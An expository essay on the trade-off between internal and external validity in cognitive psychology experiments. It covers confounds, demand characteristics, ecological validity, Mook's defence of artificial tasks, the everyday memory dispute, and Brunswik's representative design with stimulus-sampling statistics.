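# Controlled experiments in cognitive psychology and the trade-off between internal and external validity

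## Experimental control, internal validity and external validity

Cognitive psychology is the study of how people perceive, pay attention, remember, read and reason. Much of its evidence comes from short laboratory tasks that look nothing like ordinary life. In the Stroop task, a participant sees the word RED printed in blue ink, has to say "blue" as fast as possible, and then repeats the task with many other words. In a garden-path experiment, a participant presses a key to reveal each word of a sentence such as "While the boy washed the dog barked at the postman", which seems to be about a boy washing a dog until the word "barked" appears. In a verbal interference experiment, a participant solves a puzzle while repeating the days of the week aloud to keep the language system busy.

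Experiments in cognitive psychology often use tasks that people don't do in everyday life. Ordinary behaviour mixes many mental processes together, and an artificial task may separate one of them from the rest. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the findings also hold outside the laboratory, and the debate relies on a few technical terms, including internal and external validity.

### Control conditions, confounds and random assignment

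Suppose a researcher wants to know whether background speech makes it harder to memorise a list of words. Twenty students learn the list while a recording of someone talking plays, and another twenty learn it in silence. The silent condition is the control condition, the baseline for the comparison. The speech group remembers fewer words.

The difference between the silent and speech groups may have had nothing to do with speech. If the first twenty students to sign up all went into the silent group, that group has the keener students. If the speech group was tested after lunch, its members may just have been sleepy. Each is a confound, a second difference between the conditions that could explain the result. Field and Hole (2002), in *How to design and report experiments*, give starker examples, such as putting volunteers in one group and non-volunteers in the other.

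The standard remedy is random assignment. The researcher tosses a coin as each student arrives, so that chance spreads keenness, sleepiness and every other trait across the two groups, including traits that nobody thought of. The groups will still differ a little, but the researcher can calculate how large a difference chance alone would tend to produce. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), credit the idea to W. A. McCall, who recommended "groups equated by chance" to educational researchers in 1923, two years before the statistician R. A. Fisher published the first edition of his handbook. They think the intuitive alternative, matching similar people by hand, misleads more often than it helps.

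In many cognitive tasks, such as the Stroop task, each participant usually completes every condition, and the researcher randomises the order of the trials rather than assigning participants to conditions at random.

Assigning participants by coin toss does not remove every confound. In the example, one group heard speech and the other heard nothing, so the conditions differ in sound of any kind as well as in speech. Only a better control condition, such as a steady hiss at the same loudness, can separate the two. Much of the skill in cognitive psychology lies in choices like this one. These choices also make experiments artificial, because any feature of a natural situation that might affect the result has to be the same in both conditions or absent.

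### Four kinds of validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the terms internal and external validity in a 1957 article. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, quote his definitions. Internal validity concerns whether the experimental stimulus made "some significant difference in this specific instance", and external validity concerns the "populations, settings, and variables" to which the effect generalises.

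Campbell and Stanley kept the distinction almost unchanged and listed threats to each kind of validity. They regard internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret any experiment. Threats to it include outside events between a first and a second measurement, participants growing tired or hungry, practice gained from the first test, and more people dropping out of one group than the other. They consider the question of external validity never completely answerable, for the same reason that no number of observations ever completely justifies a general law. One threat to external validity, which they call the "reactive effects of experimental arrangements", matters especially for laboratory tasks, because people may respond to a treatment in a particular way because they are in an experiment.

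Campbell later said that he coined the term "external validity" for the threats that randomisation does not address, because Fisher's randomised experiments had become so prestigious in the 1950s that students thought randomisation dealt with every threat to validity. Shadish and his co-authors, including Campbell, note that this cannot be the full explanation, since Campbell's list of threats to internal validity included dropout, which random assignment does not prevent.

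In 1979 Thomas Cook and Campbell split the two kinds of validity into four. The table applies these four to the background-speech experiment. It uses Shadish and colleagues' broad sense of external validity, which covers materials and measures as well as people and settings.

| Kind | What it concerns | How the experiment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion validity | Whether the manipulation and the outcome vary together, and how strongly | Forty people are too few to tell a real difference from luck |
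| Internal validity | How well the study supports the claim that the manipulation, and nothing else, caused the difference | The speech group came in after lunch |
| Construct validity | How well a task or score measures the process or trait that the researcher names | The recording distracts people because it is loud, and speech has no special effect |
| External validity | How well the causal finding holds for other people, materials, settings and measures | The effect appears with lists of unrelated words and vanishes with a newspaper article |

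Construct validity is the least intuitive of these. If the recording was merely loud, playing it did cause the students to remember less, but the researcher has misnamed the cause. Shadish and colleagues open their account with a famous mistake of this type. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst examined the performance and concluded that the horse was responding to subtle signals from people who expected it to start or stop. Observers had wrongly inferred arithmetic ability from the tapping. Shadish and colleagues accordingly treat validity as a property of inferences, not designs, so strictly speaking no experiment "has" internal validity, although people commonly say that experiments do.

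### The trade-off

The usual argument for a trade-off is that each feature a researcher fixes makes the causal claim safer but leaves one more question open about where else the claim is true. To make sure that only speech can explain the difference, the researcher uses one recording at one volume, one kind of word list, one quiet room and students of about the same age. All of these vary outside the laboratory, and an effect that matters there has to persist despite this variation.

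Campbell and Stanley write that internal and external validity are "frequently at odds", because features that increase one may jeopardise the other, but that the ideal is still a design strong in both. They thought such a design was especially important in research on teaching, where the researcher knows what sort of classroom the results should apply to. Shadish and colleagues describe the same conflict among the other kinds of validity. A more diverse group of participants helps external validity but can make an effect harder to detect. Strictly standardising a treatment makes it clearer what the treatment is, but also makes it less like what practitioners do.

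Experimenters have less control when they study memory in everyday life. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* (2004), Kvavilashvili and Ellis discuss experiments in which people had to remember to post a card or make a phone call at an agreed time during their normal week. These tasks are very lifelike, but the experimenter cannot control who writes the appointment in a diary, or who remembers but does not bother to do the task. Kvavilashvili and Ellis quote the memory researcher Alan Baddeley, who sees the controversy as essentially a tension between control and "the need to preserve the essence of the phenomenon under investigation".

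Shadish and colleagues warn against equating internal validity with the laboratory and external validity with the field. A field experiment can support a causal claim very well, and researchers can then ask whether its finding would generalise to the laboratory.

### Demand characteristics

Participants also know that they are in an experiment, which can change how they respond. Martin Orne (1962) reports in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that when an experimenter asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they tended to ask "Why?" A similar group, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically asked "Where?"

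Orne, who studied hypnosis, wanted a task so dull that people who were not hypnotised would soon refuse to continue. His team gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In a second version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least thirty-two pieces before starting the next. They still continued for several hours, and later explained that they had taken the task for a test of endurance or something similar. Orne makes clear that these were informal trials with three or four people in a group, so they illustrate compliance without measuring it.

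Orne proposed that participants want the study to succeed and look for its purpose so that they can help. Demand characteristics are the cues they use to infer the study's purpose or what the researcher expects. These cues can come from campus gossip, the experimenter's manner or the procedure itself. For example, participants who take the same test twice, with a treatment in between, are likely to guess that their scores should change.

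Participants' guesses about the hypothesis can damage both internal and external validity. They can produce a difference that the researcher wrongly attributes to the manipulation, and that difference may disappear in settings where nobody is trying to please an experimenter. In one of Orne's studies, only the participants who could state the hypothesis showed the effect. Guessing can also work against the hypothesis, since people who find the purpose too obvious may overcorrect in an effort to be honest. Orne believed that every experiment has demand characteristics, and that only research could establish where they matter much. Their effect in hypnosis studies may differ from their effect in a task that measures color-naming times in milliseconds.

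### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Orne called the question of whether results hold outside the experiment "the problem of ecological validity". In a footnote he credited the term to the psychologist Egon Brunswik and explained it as "appropriate generalization from the laboratory to nonexperimental situations". Brunswik had coined the term in the 1940s with a different meaning.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) explain in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* that Brunswik's ecological validity was a correlation coefficient relating a cue that reaches the senses to the thing in the environment that it signals. Cue validity is a less confusing name for it. For example, the size of an image on the retina is a useful but imperfect cue to the size of an object, because large objects tend to cast large images, but so do small ones close to the eye. Someone could measure both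 sizes for many objects in everyday scenes and correlate them. A correlation near 1 would mean that image size is an excellent guide to object size, and one near 0 that it is useless. This correlation describes the environment and does not depend on any experiment.

Brunswik also worried about generalising from experiments. His remedy was "representative design", in which researchers sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Holleman and colleagues, following earlier historians, hold that later writers conflated this idea with ecological validity. Orne's footnote is an early example. Orne thanks Ulric Neisser, among others, for comments. In the 1970s Neisser became the best-known critic of laboratory memory research and complained that it lacked ecological validity in the new sense. The acknowledgement shows that the two were in contact, but it does not prove that Neisser took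 the usage from Orne.

Today "ecological validity" usually means either how closely a study resembles everyday conditions or how well its results carry over to them. Kvavilashvili and Ellis call these representativeness and generalizability, and a study can have one without the other. Some specialists use the term more narrowly. Clinicians who test people with brain injuries use it to mean how well a test score predicts trouble with daily activities such as cooking or shopping. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner used it to mean whether participants experience the environment as the investigator supposes they do. By his definition, an unfamiliar laboratory room can suit a study of how children behave in unfamiliar places. The term has since spread to engineering, where Pinson (2025), in *Ecological Validity*, finds its definitions "ambiguous and confusing".

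Some psychologists would drop the term "ecological validity" altogether. In *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, Kihlstrom (2021) defends both of its meanings, arguing that they are connected because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines whether the experiment generalises.

### Thorndike, Mills and the cats

The dispute is older than these terms. In 1898 Edward Thorndike, in *Animal Intelligence*, reported experiments in which cats had to escape from "puzzle boxes" to reach food. He complained that earlier books had all been about animal intelligence and never about animal stupidity. In his experiments, the cats apparently could not learn to escape by watching another cat or by having a person move their paws through the action.

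Wesley Mills, a physiologist at McGill University in Montreal who kept many animals, published *The Nature and Development of Animal Intelligence* that same year. He knew the older literature was weak, and remarked in the preface how easy it would be to collect more anecdotes. But he thought Thorndike had gone badly wrong, and attacked him in the *Psychological Review*. Murray (1990), in *A Canadian Pioneer of Comparative Psychology*, calls the attack "surprisingly scathing". (Murray dates it to 1905, but Thorndike's answer, *A reply to "The nature of animal intelligence and the methods of investigating it"*, came out in 1899.) Mills objected that a cat shut in a box has little chance to show what intelligence it has. He countered Thorndike's results with anecdotes of cats that learned by imitation and dogs that learned by being led through a movement.

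Mills and Thorndike each found a real weakness in the other's evidence. In present-day terms, Mills was attacking the external validity of the puzzle box, and probably its construct validity too, since he doubted that escaping from a box was a fair measure of intelligence. Thorndike objected that stories from admiring owners could not show how an animal had come to do something clever.

Mills's ideal study would have followed a dog continuously for its first year, with an observer the dog never noticed recording "the precise conditions". This would have been observation in natural surroundings, but it would also have produced a complete record of the animal's experience, which is one of the things experimenters want from a laboratory. He came fairly close to this in his diaries of newborn animals, and he also did small experiments. He put a St Bernard puppy on a raised surface on its first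 day of life and saw it grow uneasy at the edge and spread its claws. Three days later he repeated the test with slight changes and tried a tortoise for comparison. Murray quotes his report that the tortoise "walked or tumbled off".

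## The case for artificial tasks

Thirty years before Thorndike timed how long his cats took to escape, the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders timed people to find out how long a single mental step takes. Nobody can perform one mental step on its own, so he gave people two tasks that differed by one step and subtracted one time from the other. Many tasks in cognitive psychology refine this method, and their defenders argue that ordinary behaviour rarely offers two tasks that differ by only one step.

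### Subtraction and additive factors

Donders published his method in 1868. Suppose a participant sits in front of a lamp and does three tasks, with these invented average times:

| Task | What the participant does | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | Presses a key whenever the lamp lights up | 220 milliseconds |
| Go/no-go | Presses the key if the light is red and does nothing if it is green | 290 milliseconds |
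| Choice | Presses the left key for red and the right key for green | 350 milliseconds |

All three tasks involve seeing the light and moving a finger. The go/no-go task also involves telling red from green, so that step takes 290 − 220 = 70 milliseconds. The choice task also involves deciding which key to press, which takes 350 − 290 = 60 milliseconds. A driver who brakes at a red light also has to see it, recognise the colour, choose a pedal and move a foot, but a stopwatch in the car would measure only the total time.

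The subtraction works only if adding a step leaves all the other steps unchanged, an assumption that psychologists call pure insertion. This assumption can easily fail. Someone who has to press the key for every light can have a finger ready to go, while someone who has to wait for red may hold back a little, making the movement itself, say, 20 milliseconds slower. Telling red from green then takes only 50 milliseconds, but the researcher, who sees only the total times, still calculates 70. Oswald Külpe and others criticised the method on such grounds in the 1890s.

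In 1969 the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method. The researcher keeps the steps in a task the same and varies two factors that might slow them down. If the factors affect different steps, and each step finishes before the next begins, the delays should add up. If they affect the same step, the combined delay will usually be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate delays.

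Sternberg's own memory-search task is a good example. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, uses it to explain how experimenters test theories about processes that they cannot observe. Participants memorise one, two or four digits, then see a single digit, the probe, and respond as fast as they can whether it was in the set. They might search memory in at least three ways:

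- If they compare the probe with all the digits at once, the size of the set should make no difference to their times.
- If they go through the digits one by one and stop at a match, times should rise with the size of the set, but only half as steeply for "yes" as for "no", because on average they find the match about halfway through.
- If they go through the whole set every time, even after finding a match, both lines should rise equally steeply.

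Sternberg found that both lines rose by about 38 milliseconds per digit. This favoured the third possibility, which sounds wasteful and which few people would have guessed from their own experience of remembering.

Sternberg also blurred the probe. Suppose blurring adds 60 milliseconds to the response time when the participant is holding one digit in mind. If it only makes the probe harder to read, it should still add 60 milliseconds with four digits. If it slows every comparison, it should add about 240. Sternberg found that the delay was nearly constant once participants had practised, although in their first session it grew somewhat with the number of digits. Reading the probe and searching memory therefore looked like separate steps.

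The repair also makes assumptions, mainly that the steps happen one after another. James Townsend and other theorists later showed that a search of all the digits at once can produce the same rising lines if the digits share a limited capacity. So even a tightly controlled experiment may fail to distinguish between two theories, and choosing between them usually requires another artificial task.

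Researchers can also isolate a process by making two activities compete for it. In 1968 Lee Brooks asked participants to picture a block capital F and go round its corners in their minds, classifying each one by its position. They were much slower when they answered by pointing to printed letters than when they said "yes" or "no". When participants instead went through a memorised sentence and classified each word as a noun or not, speaking was slower than pointing, so the awkwardness of pointing cannot alone explain the first result. The reversal suggests that picturing a letter competes with pointing for some spatial process, and that holding a sentence in mind competes with speech.

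### Mook's defence of external invalidity

Sternberg wasn't trying to find out how long people take to search four digits in daily life, and nobody needs to know that. In 1983 Douglas Mook, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, made the point more generally in an article called *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Critics kept faulting experiments for failing to generalise to real life, and Mook replied that researchers often don't intend them to. He also described several uses of an experiment that don't depend on its results generalising in this way.

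An experiment can show that something is possible even if it rarely happens. In the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a red Datsun at a road junction, then asked them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Many later picked the sign mentioned in the question as the one they had seen. This showed that a misleading question can change what a witness reports, which challenges the belief that memory works like a recording, even if we don't know how often this happens in police interviews.

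Artificial conditions may also make a result more impressive if the effect appears where we would not expect it. The Stroop effect is arguably an example. Participants know that the printed word is irrelevant and have every reason to ignore it, but it still slows their answers.

Mook's next use for artificial tasks is to create conditions that have no counterpart in life. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* describes a 1968 study by Robert Zajonc, who wanted to know whether people come to like something merely because they have encountered it often. He could not test this with real words, since people may use a word often because it refers to something good. Instead, he showed Americans fictitious Turkish words and fake Chinese characters, some many times and others only a few. The more often participants had seen a word or character, the more they thought it meant something good.

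For cognitive psychology, the most important use of artificial tasks is testing theories. The researcher works out what should happen in the laboratory if a theory is right, then checks whether it does. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, give an example from social psychology. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who speak against their beliefs for no good reason feel a tension, which they can relieve by changing their beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants spend an hour filling trays with spools and turning wooden pegs, then asked them to tell the next person that it had been fun. Some received $20 for the lie and others a trivial sum. Those paid the trivial sum later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

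Wilson and colleagues compare this with a hypothetical study at a school board meeting, in which a researcher notes what each speaker says in public and afterwards asks what they privately think. The setting would be real and the topic important, but most speakers would presumably say what they already believed, so the researcher would learn little about people who argue against their beliefs.

### Harlow's cloth and wire mothers

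Mook's best-known example is Harlow's (1958) study of infant monkeys, *The Nature of Love*. Most psychologists at the time thought that an infant becomes attached to its mother because she feeds it, and it learns to associate her with relief from hunger, a basic drive. Natural observation could hardly test this explanation, because a monkey's mother both provides milk and is soft to cling to.

Harlow separated milk from soft contact. He built one artificial mother from a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and another from wire mesh. Both were warm, and an infant could cling to either. Each of eight newborn macaques had both mothers next to its cage. For four of them only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did. The infants could go to either mother at any time, and an automatic recorder logged the time they spent on each.

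Both groups of infants spent far more time on the cloth mother, even those fed by the wire mother, and the difference persisted over 165 days of testing. As they got older, the infants fed by the wire mother became less responsive to her and more responsive to the cloth mother, the opposite of what would happen if affection came from feeding. When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they sought out the cloth mother regardless of which one fed them.

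Harlow's monkeys grew up in extremely unnatural conditions. But, as Mook pointed out, Harlow concluded that the hunger-based explanation of attachment was wrong, not that wild monkeys would choose terry cloth over wire. That explanation applied to any infant that feeds from a mother, so results from eight caged monkeys were enough to cast serious doubt on it.

Harlow also believed that "contact comfort" had long been a source of affection throughout the animal kingdom, though he admitted that he had no experimental data to support this. Mook's argument defends the narrow conclusion about hunger much better than this broader claim, which concerns animals that Harlow had not tested.

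Mook did think that external validity matters when the researcher intends to generalise. Chow discusses Mook's comparison with agricultural research, in which a scientist tests a fertiliser to advise farmers to use it. The soil and seed in the trial then have to resemble those on the farms. The same applies to a psychologist who tests a revision technique to recommend it to schools.

### Why resemblance can weaken a test

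Mook argued that an experiment need not resemble the phenomenon it is meant to explain. Chow thinks Mook conceded too much, and argues that resemblance can make the experiment worse.

His example is a wet freeway. It may have rained, or someone may have washed the road. To find out which, an investigator would do better to climb a ten-metre tree beside the road and feel the leaves than to look at the streets in a nearby town. The streets are more like the freeway, but someone may have washed them too, whereas rain would wet the leaves and a road-cleaning crew probably wouldn't. Any theory worth considering already fits the phenomenon that prompted it, so rival theories tend to make the same predictions about similar cases. Their predictions are more likely to differ for unusual cases, such as how fast someone can search four digits for a match.

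In *Beyond External Validity* (1983), Calder, Phillips and Tybout took a similar position in a dispute about consumer research. They regarded external validity as a question about applying research, and as relatively unimportant when testing a theory.

### The everyday memory dispute

Memory researchers argued about this the longest and most angrily. Their dispute began in 1978, when Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 textbook had helped establish cognitive psychology, attacked the field in the opening talk at the first conference on practical aspects of memory.

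Neisser accused psychologists of a "thundering silence" on the questions that interest everyone else, such as why people remember so little of early childhood, and why they forget appointments yet can find their way around their home town after thirty years away. After a century of experiments, he argued, psychologists could report that practice helps and that meaningful material is easier to remember, which even kindergartners already know. He also doubted that "forgetting" was a single thing to be explained, any more than crime is.

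Eleven years later, the Yale psychologists Banaji and Crowder replied in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* with a parable about an imaginary "everyday chemistry movement" that urged chemists to leave their unnatural test tubes and study rising dough, curdling sauces and rusting armour. Chemistry would have made no progress if such a movement had prevailed. A chemist can learn more about why dough rises by experimenting on yeast than by observing bakeries. Findings can be obvious, as Neisser complained, and still need explaining, just as physicists had to explain why objects fall. Many common beliefs about memory are also false, such as the belief that repeating something by rote makes people more likely to recall it later.

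Banaji and Crowder thought Neisser had confused realistic methods with general results. They separated the two in a two-by-two table, shown here with examples from their article.

| | Results generalise widely | Results generalise poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic method** | The ideal, which nobody disputes | Interviews about real traffic accidents |
| **Artificial method** | Experiments on when to repeat material | The worst case, which nobody defends |

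In the accident study, Margarita Diges examined whether stereotypes about drivers affect what people remember of a crash. She interviewed people about their beliefs only after the accident, which may itself have changed those beliefs. She could not know what each person had seen, and only 13 of 500 cases were suitable for analysis. Banaji and Crowder add that real situations vary so much that a result from one uncontrolled situation may not hold in another. I think this is their best point, because it applies even when the only aim is to predict everyday behaviour.

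In an experiment by Thomas Landauer and Robert Bjork, participants memorised made-up names on a screen. Repeating a name after longer and longer gaps greatly improved recall. Although the setting was artificial, anyone learning names or vocabulary can use the result.

Early research on emotion and memory shows how realism can do harm. Some researchers found that people remember pleasant things better than unpleasant ones, while others found that people remember both better than neutral things. The first group had typically asked about real memories, such as Christmas holidays, and the second had typically used material constructed in the laboratory. Studies of real memories were popular partly because their results suited the psychoanalytic idea of repression. But people may think back to a good Christmas more often than to a bad one, and researchers who begin studying these memories after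 the holiday cannot remove the confound of extra rehearsal.

The parable is less convincing than this example. A chemist can check that the yeast in the flask is the same organism as the yeast in the dough, but Neisser's side doubted that memory for word lists involves the same processes as memory for a holiday. Banaji and Crowder also picked weak everyday studies and strong laboratory ones. They did, however, write that researchers need to test applications of laboratory results "assiduously".

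*American Psychologist*, which had published Banaji and Crowder's article, printed several replies in January 1991. In one, Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner defended research in everyday settings. A few years earlier they had asked children to take cupcakes out of an oven after half an hour, and watched how often the children looked at the clock while playing a video game. At home, many children checked often at first, then relaxed, then checked again near the end. Children in an unfamiliar laboratory tended not to show this efficient pattern. A researcher who tested children only in the laboratory would have underestimated them. Because Ceci and Bronfenbrenner kept the task the same in both places, their study also avoided the faults that Banaji and Crowder had found in the accident interviews.

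Harry Bahrick, another of the respondents, had tested people on the Spanish they learned at school up to fifty years earlier, a delay that no laboratory experiment could impose. Endel Tulving replied in *Memory Research Is Not a Zero-Sum Game* that neither approach needed to defeat the other. Neisser also replied. He had already softened his view of laboratory methods before the 1989 attack, as Banaji and Crowder acknowledged.

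### What the situation means to participants

Both sides in the memory dispute tended to judge a study's realism by how it looks. Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argue that the meaning participants give to the situation and to their own actions matters more. They were defending experiments on aggression, including those on the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a gun makes people more aggressive. People hardly ever give each other electric shocks outside a laboratory, but doing so may have the same psychology as a punch if the participant means to hurt the other person, and probably doesn't if the participant thinks of it as helping with a lesson.

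This gives defenders of artificial tasks a better answer to the charge of artificiality, but it also requires them to find out what participants think they are doing. That is hard when, as Orne found, participants are trying to guess what the experimenter wants. Berkowitz and Donnerstein themselves treat generalisation as an empirical question that nobody can settle by inspecting the laboratory.

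### Does the process operate elsewhere?

Harlow's experiment makes Mook's argument look stronger than it usually is, because Harlow was refuting a theory, and one clear failure can disprove a general claim wherever it occurs. Most experimenters, however, report that their theory passed the test. By Chow's own logic, this shows only that the theory has not been refuted, and the theory may still hold true only in the laboratory. The process it describes might be a strategy that people invent for hundreds of identical trials, as a critic could suspect of Sternberg's memory search. Or the process might operate everywhere but be so weak that other influences normally outweigh it.

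Chow answers that anyone who doubts that a theory applies to a new situation needs a theoretical reason, not just the fact that the situation is different. That seems fair for rain, since everyone already knows it falls on leaves and roads alike. But psychologists seldom know anything comparable about a mental process they have observed in one task.

Research on stereotype threat shows what can go wrong when people generalize from experiments. Stereotype threat occurs when people do worse on a test because they worry about confirming a bad stereotype of their group. Many experimenters have produced the effect, but *Unjustified generalization* points out that showing it can occur does not establish how much of a real gap in test scores it explains. The effect appears to shrink as the experiments become more like real high-stakes exams. The experiments may still be good evidence that the effect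 can happen.

A narrower defence survives this objection. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, accepts that an experiment can test a theory without external validity, but argues that researchers need it when they document phenomena, develop theories or advise policymakers. If researchers build a theory to explain results from one task and then test it with the same task, the theory can keep passing while explaining little else. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, go further, arguing that researchers who neglect construct and external validity undermine their own aim of understanding causes.

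Researchers can test whether a laboratory finding holds in ordinary life by deriving a new prediction from it and checking that prediction. Banaji and Crowder describe an example. Alan Baddeley and his colleagues had found in the laboratory that people can repeat back fewer words when the words take longer to say, even if the number of letters and syllables is the same. N. C. Ellis and R. A. Hennelly noticed that the names of the digits take longer to say in Welsh than in English. If Baddeley's result held outside the laboratory, Welsh-speaking children should score lower than English-speaking children on the part of an IQ test that involves repeating digits, but no lower on the other parts. Ellis and Hennelly found this pattern when they checked.

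## The case for sampling everyday conditions

Ellis and Hennelly's check on Welsh schoolchildren depended on a lucky observation. Brunswik wanted to avoid relying on luck for such checks, so his representative design includes everyday situations in the experiment from the start. Later critics turned his idea into a statistical argument about how many stimuli an experiment needs. Some also claim, more boldly, that a mental process may work differently when an experimenter removes it from its usual surroundings.

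### Brunswik's double standard

In the 1920s a newspaper described a crowd that could not tell which of two men on a stage was a railroad president and which was a criminal of very low intelligence. A psychologist cited the story as proof that nobody can judge intelligence or personality from appearance. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, pointed out that the crowd had only two men to judge. More respectable studies also gave their judges too few people to judge. One used 63 judges but photographs of only 12 children, and another used 323 judges but films of only 15 students.

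Brunswik said psychologists had a double standard. They tested many people so they could generalise safely to other people, but they picked a few faces, lines or words by hand and generalised to all faces, lines and words without any calculation. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) states the rule they were breaking, that results extend only to the circumstances or objects the researcher has sampled. Hammond complains that a leading journal was still publishing such studies several times a year.

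Picking conditions by hand can also create a confound. If a researcher hires one actor and one actress to find out whether people are more polite to women, the two will differ in charm, height and voice as well as in sex. Adding participants does not remove the confound, because they all meet the same two actors.

Brunswik also objected to the way experimenters controlled their variables. In a classic type of experiment, people compared the lengths of lines at a fixed distance. At a fixed distance, a longer line always casts a longer image on the retina, so the experimenter cannot tell whether people are judging the length of the line or of its image. Experimenters usually solve this with a factorial design, which combines every level of one variable with every level of the other, such as long and short lines seen from near and far. Brunswik considered this an improvement, but it removes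 correlations between variables that exist in ordinary life. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, explain why that worried him. People judge the world by several unreliable cues, and when one is missing they use another in its place. This works only because the cues are correlated, which they no longer are in a factorial design.

His alternative was representative design, in which the researcher samples situations from the target setting so that variables keep the values, frequencies and correlations they have there. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, also accept constructed stimuli that preserve those properties.

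### Sizes seen on an ordinary day

Brunswik tried the method himself in a study he published in 1944. An assistant interrupted a psychology student at irregular moments in her day, on the street, on campus and indoors. Each time, the student named whatever length had caught her attention, such as the height of a window, and estimated its size, its distance and how large it would appear in a picture. The assistant then took the measurements.

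This produced 174 situations, and Brunswik analysed the 93 in which the object faced her squarely. Her estimates of the objects' sizes correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99. She was much worse at judging the size of an object's image on the retina, and some of those errors were tenfold. Laboratory experiments had already shown that people see the size of the object rather than the size of its retinal image, an ability called size constancy. Brunswik could now say that size constancy held across a sample of everyday situations.

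The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the largest length was about 100,000 times the smallest. As Brunswik acknowledged, the student's estimates could be wrong by a factor of three and hardly change it. For objects over ten centimetres, the correlation was 0.95. The study had only one main participant, though the assistant made separate estimates and was about as accurate. The conditions were also not fully ordinary, since someone accompanied the student to measure whatever the student looked at.

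Brunswik used the same data to calculate the cue validity of image size. Across all 93 situations it was 0.70, which would make image size a fairly good cue to object size. Among the 59 objects over ten centimetres it was only 0.14. Much of the higher figure came from very small objects, which always cast small images because people cannot focus on them from closer than about ten inches. An experimenter who chose the objects by hand could have obtained almost any figure.

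### Trick questions and overconfidence

Brunswik had no evidence that sampling stimuli differently would change psychologists' conclusions, but Hoffrage and Hertwig found some in research on overconfidence. In this research, people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore?" and say how sure they are. When they say they are completely certain, they are typically right only about 80 per cent of the time. Many psychologists concluded that people are far too confident in their own knowledge.

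In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that people looked overconfident in quiz experiments because of how the questions were chosen. Someone asked whether Atlanta is larger than another city may know little about it except that it has a very busy airport, and that cities with such airports tend to be larger. Among the fifty largest American cities, this clue gives the right answer in about 60 per cent of the pairs where only one city has such an airport. A person who relies on it and claims to be 60 per cent sure therefore has the right level of confidence. But quiz writers favour questions where the obvious clue misleads, and on those the same person will look overconfident.

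The three researchers drew pairs of German cities at random. Participants got 71.7 per cent right and were on average 70.8 per cent confident. On a set of selected questions, they got 52.9 per cent right and were 66.7 per cent confident. Peter Juslin and his colleagues later compared 95 sets of selected questions with 35 representative sets, and found that overconfidence averaged 9 percentage points on the selected sets and 1 on the representative ones. Other psychologists had objected that selected questions are harder, and that people are overconfident about anything hard. Juslin's team found that difficulty did not explain the difference.

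This is probably the best evidence for representative design, though Hoffrage was reviewing a dispute in which he had taken part. Results elsewhere are mixed. Livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven features when judging pigs from invented descriptions, but fewer than three when judging photographs of real pigs. Several similar comparisons found no difference.

### People and items in one calculation

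Suppose an experimenter measures how much longer people take to read misleading sentences than plain versions of the same sentences. Some people slow down more than others, and some sentences mislead more than others. With *n* people and *m* sentences, the variance of the average slowing is

σp²/*n* + σi²/*m* + σe²/(*nm*)

where σp is the standard deviation of the effect across people, σi is its standard deviation across sentences, and σe is the remaining noise when one person reads one sentence. The square root of the total is the standard error, which indicates how much the average would vary if the experimenter repeated the study with new people and new sentences.

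Let σp and σi both be 40 milliseconds and σe be 200. With 100 people and 10 sentences, the variance is 16 + 160 + 40 = 216, so the standard error is 14.7 milliseconds. Most of the variance comes from having only ten sentences, and adding people does not reduce that part. The last column of the table gives the standard error the experimenter would calculate by treating the chosen sentences as the only ones of interest.

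| People | Sentences | Standard error | Standard error ignoring differences between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14.7 ms | 7.5 ms |
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.9 ms | 2.4 ms |
| 100 | 100 | 6.0 ms | 4.5 ms |

Testing everyone on Earth with the same ten sentences would still leave a standard error of 12.6 milliseconds. If 1,000 people slow down by an average of 20 milliseconds, an experimenter who ignores the differences between sentences will calculate that the effect is more than eight standard errors from zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The correct figure is about one and a half, so the effect might well disappear with ten other sentences.

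Herbert Clark warned language researchers about this mistake in 1973, calling it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) observe that the usual methods for planning sample sizes still leave out stimuli as a source of random variation, and offer methods that include it. The problem also arises outside language research. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a trial of a new treatment for depression, whose results should generalise to other therapists as well as to other patients.

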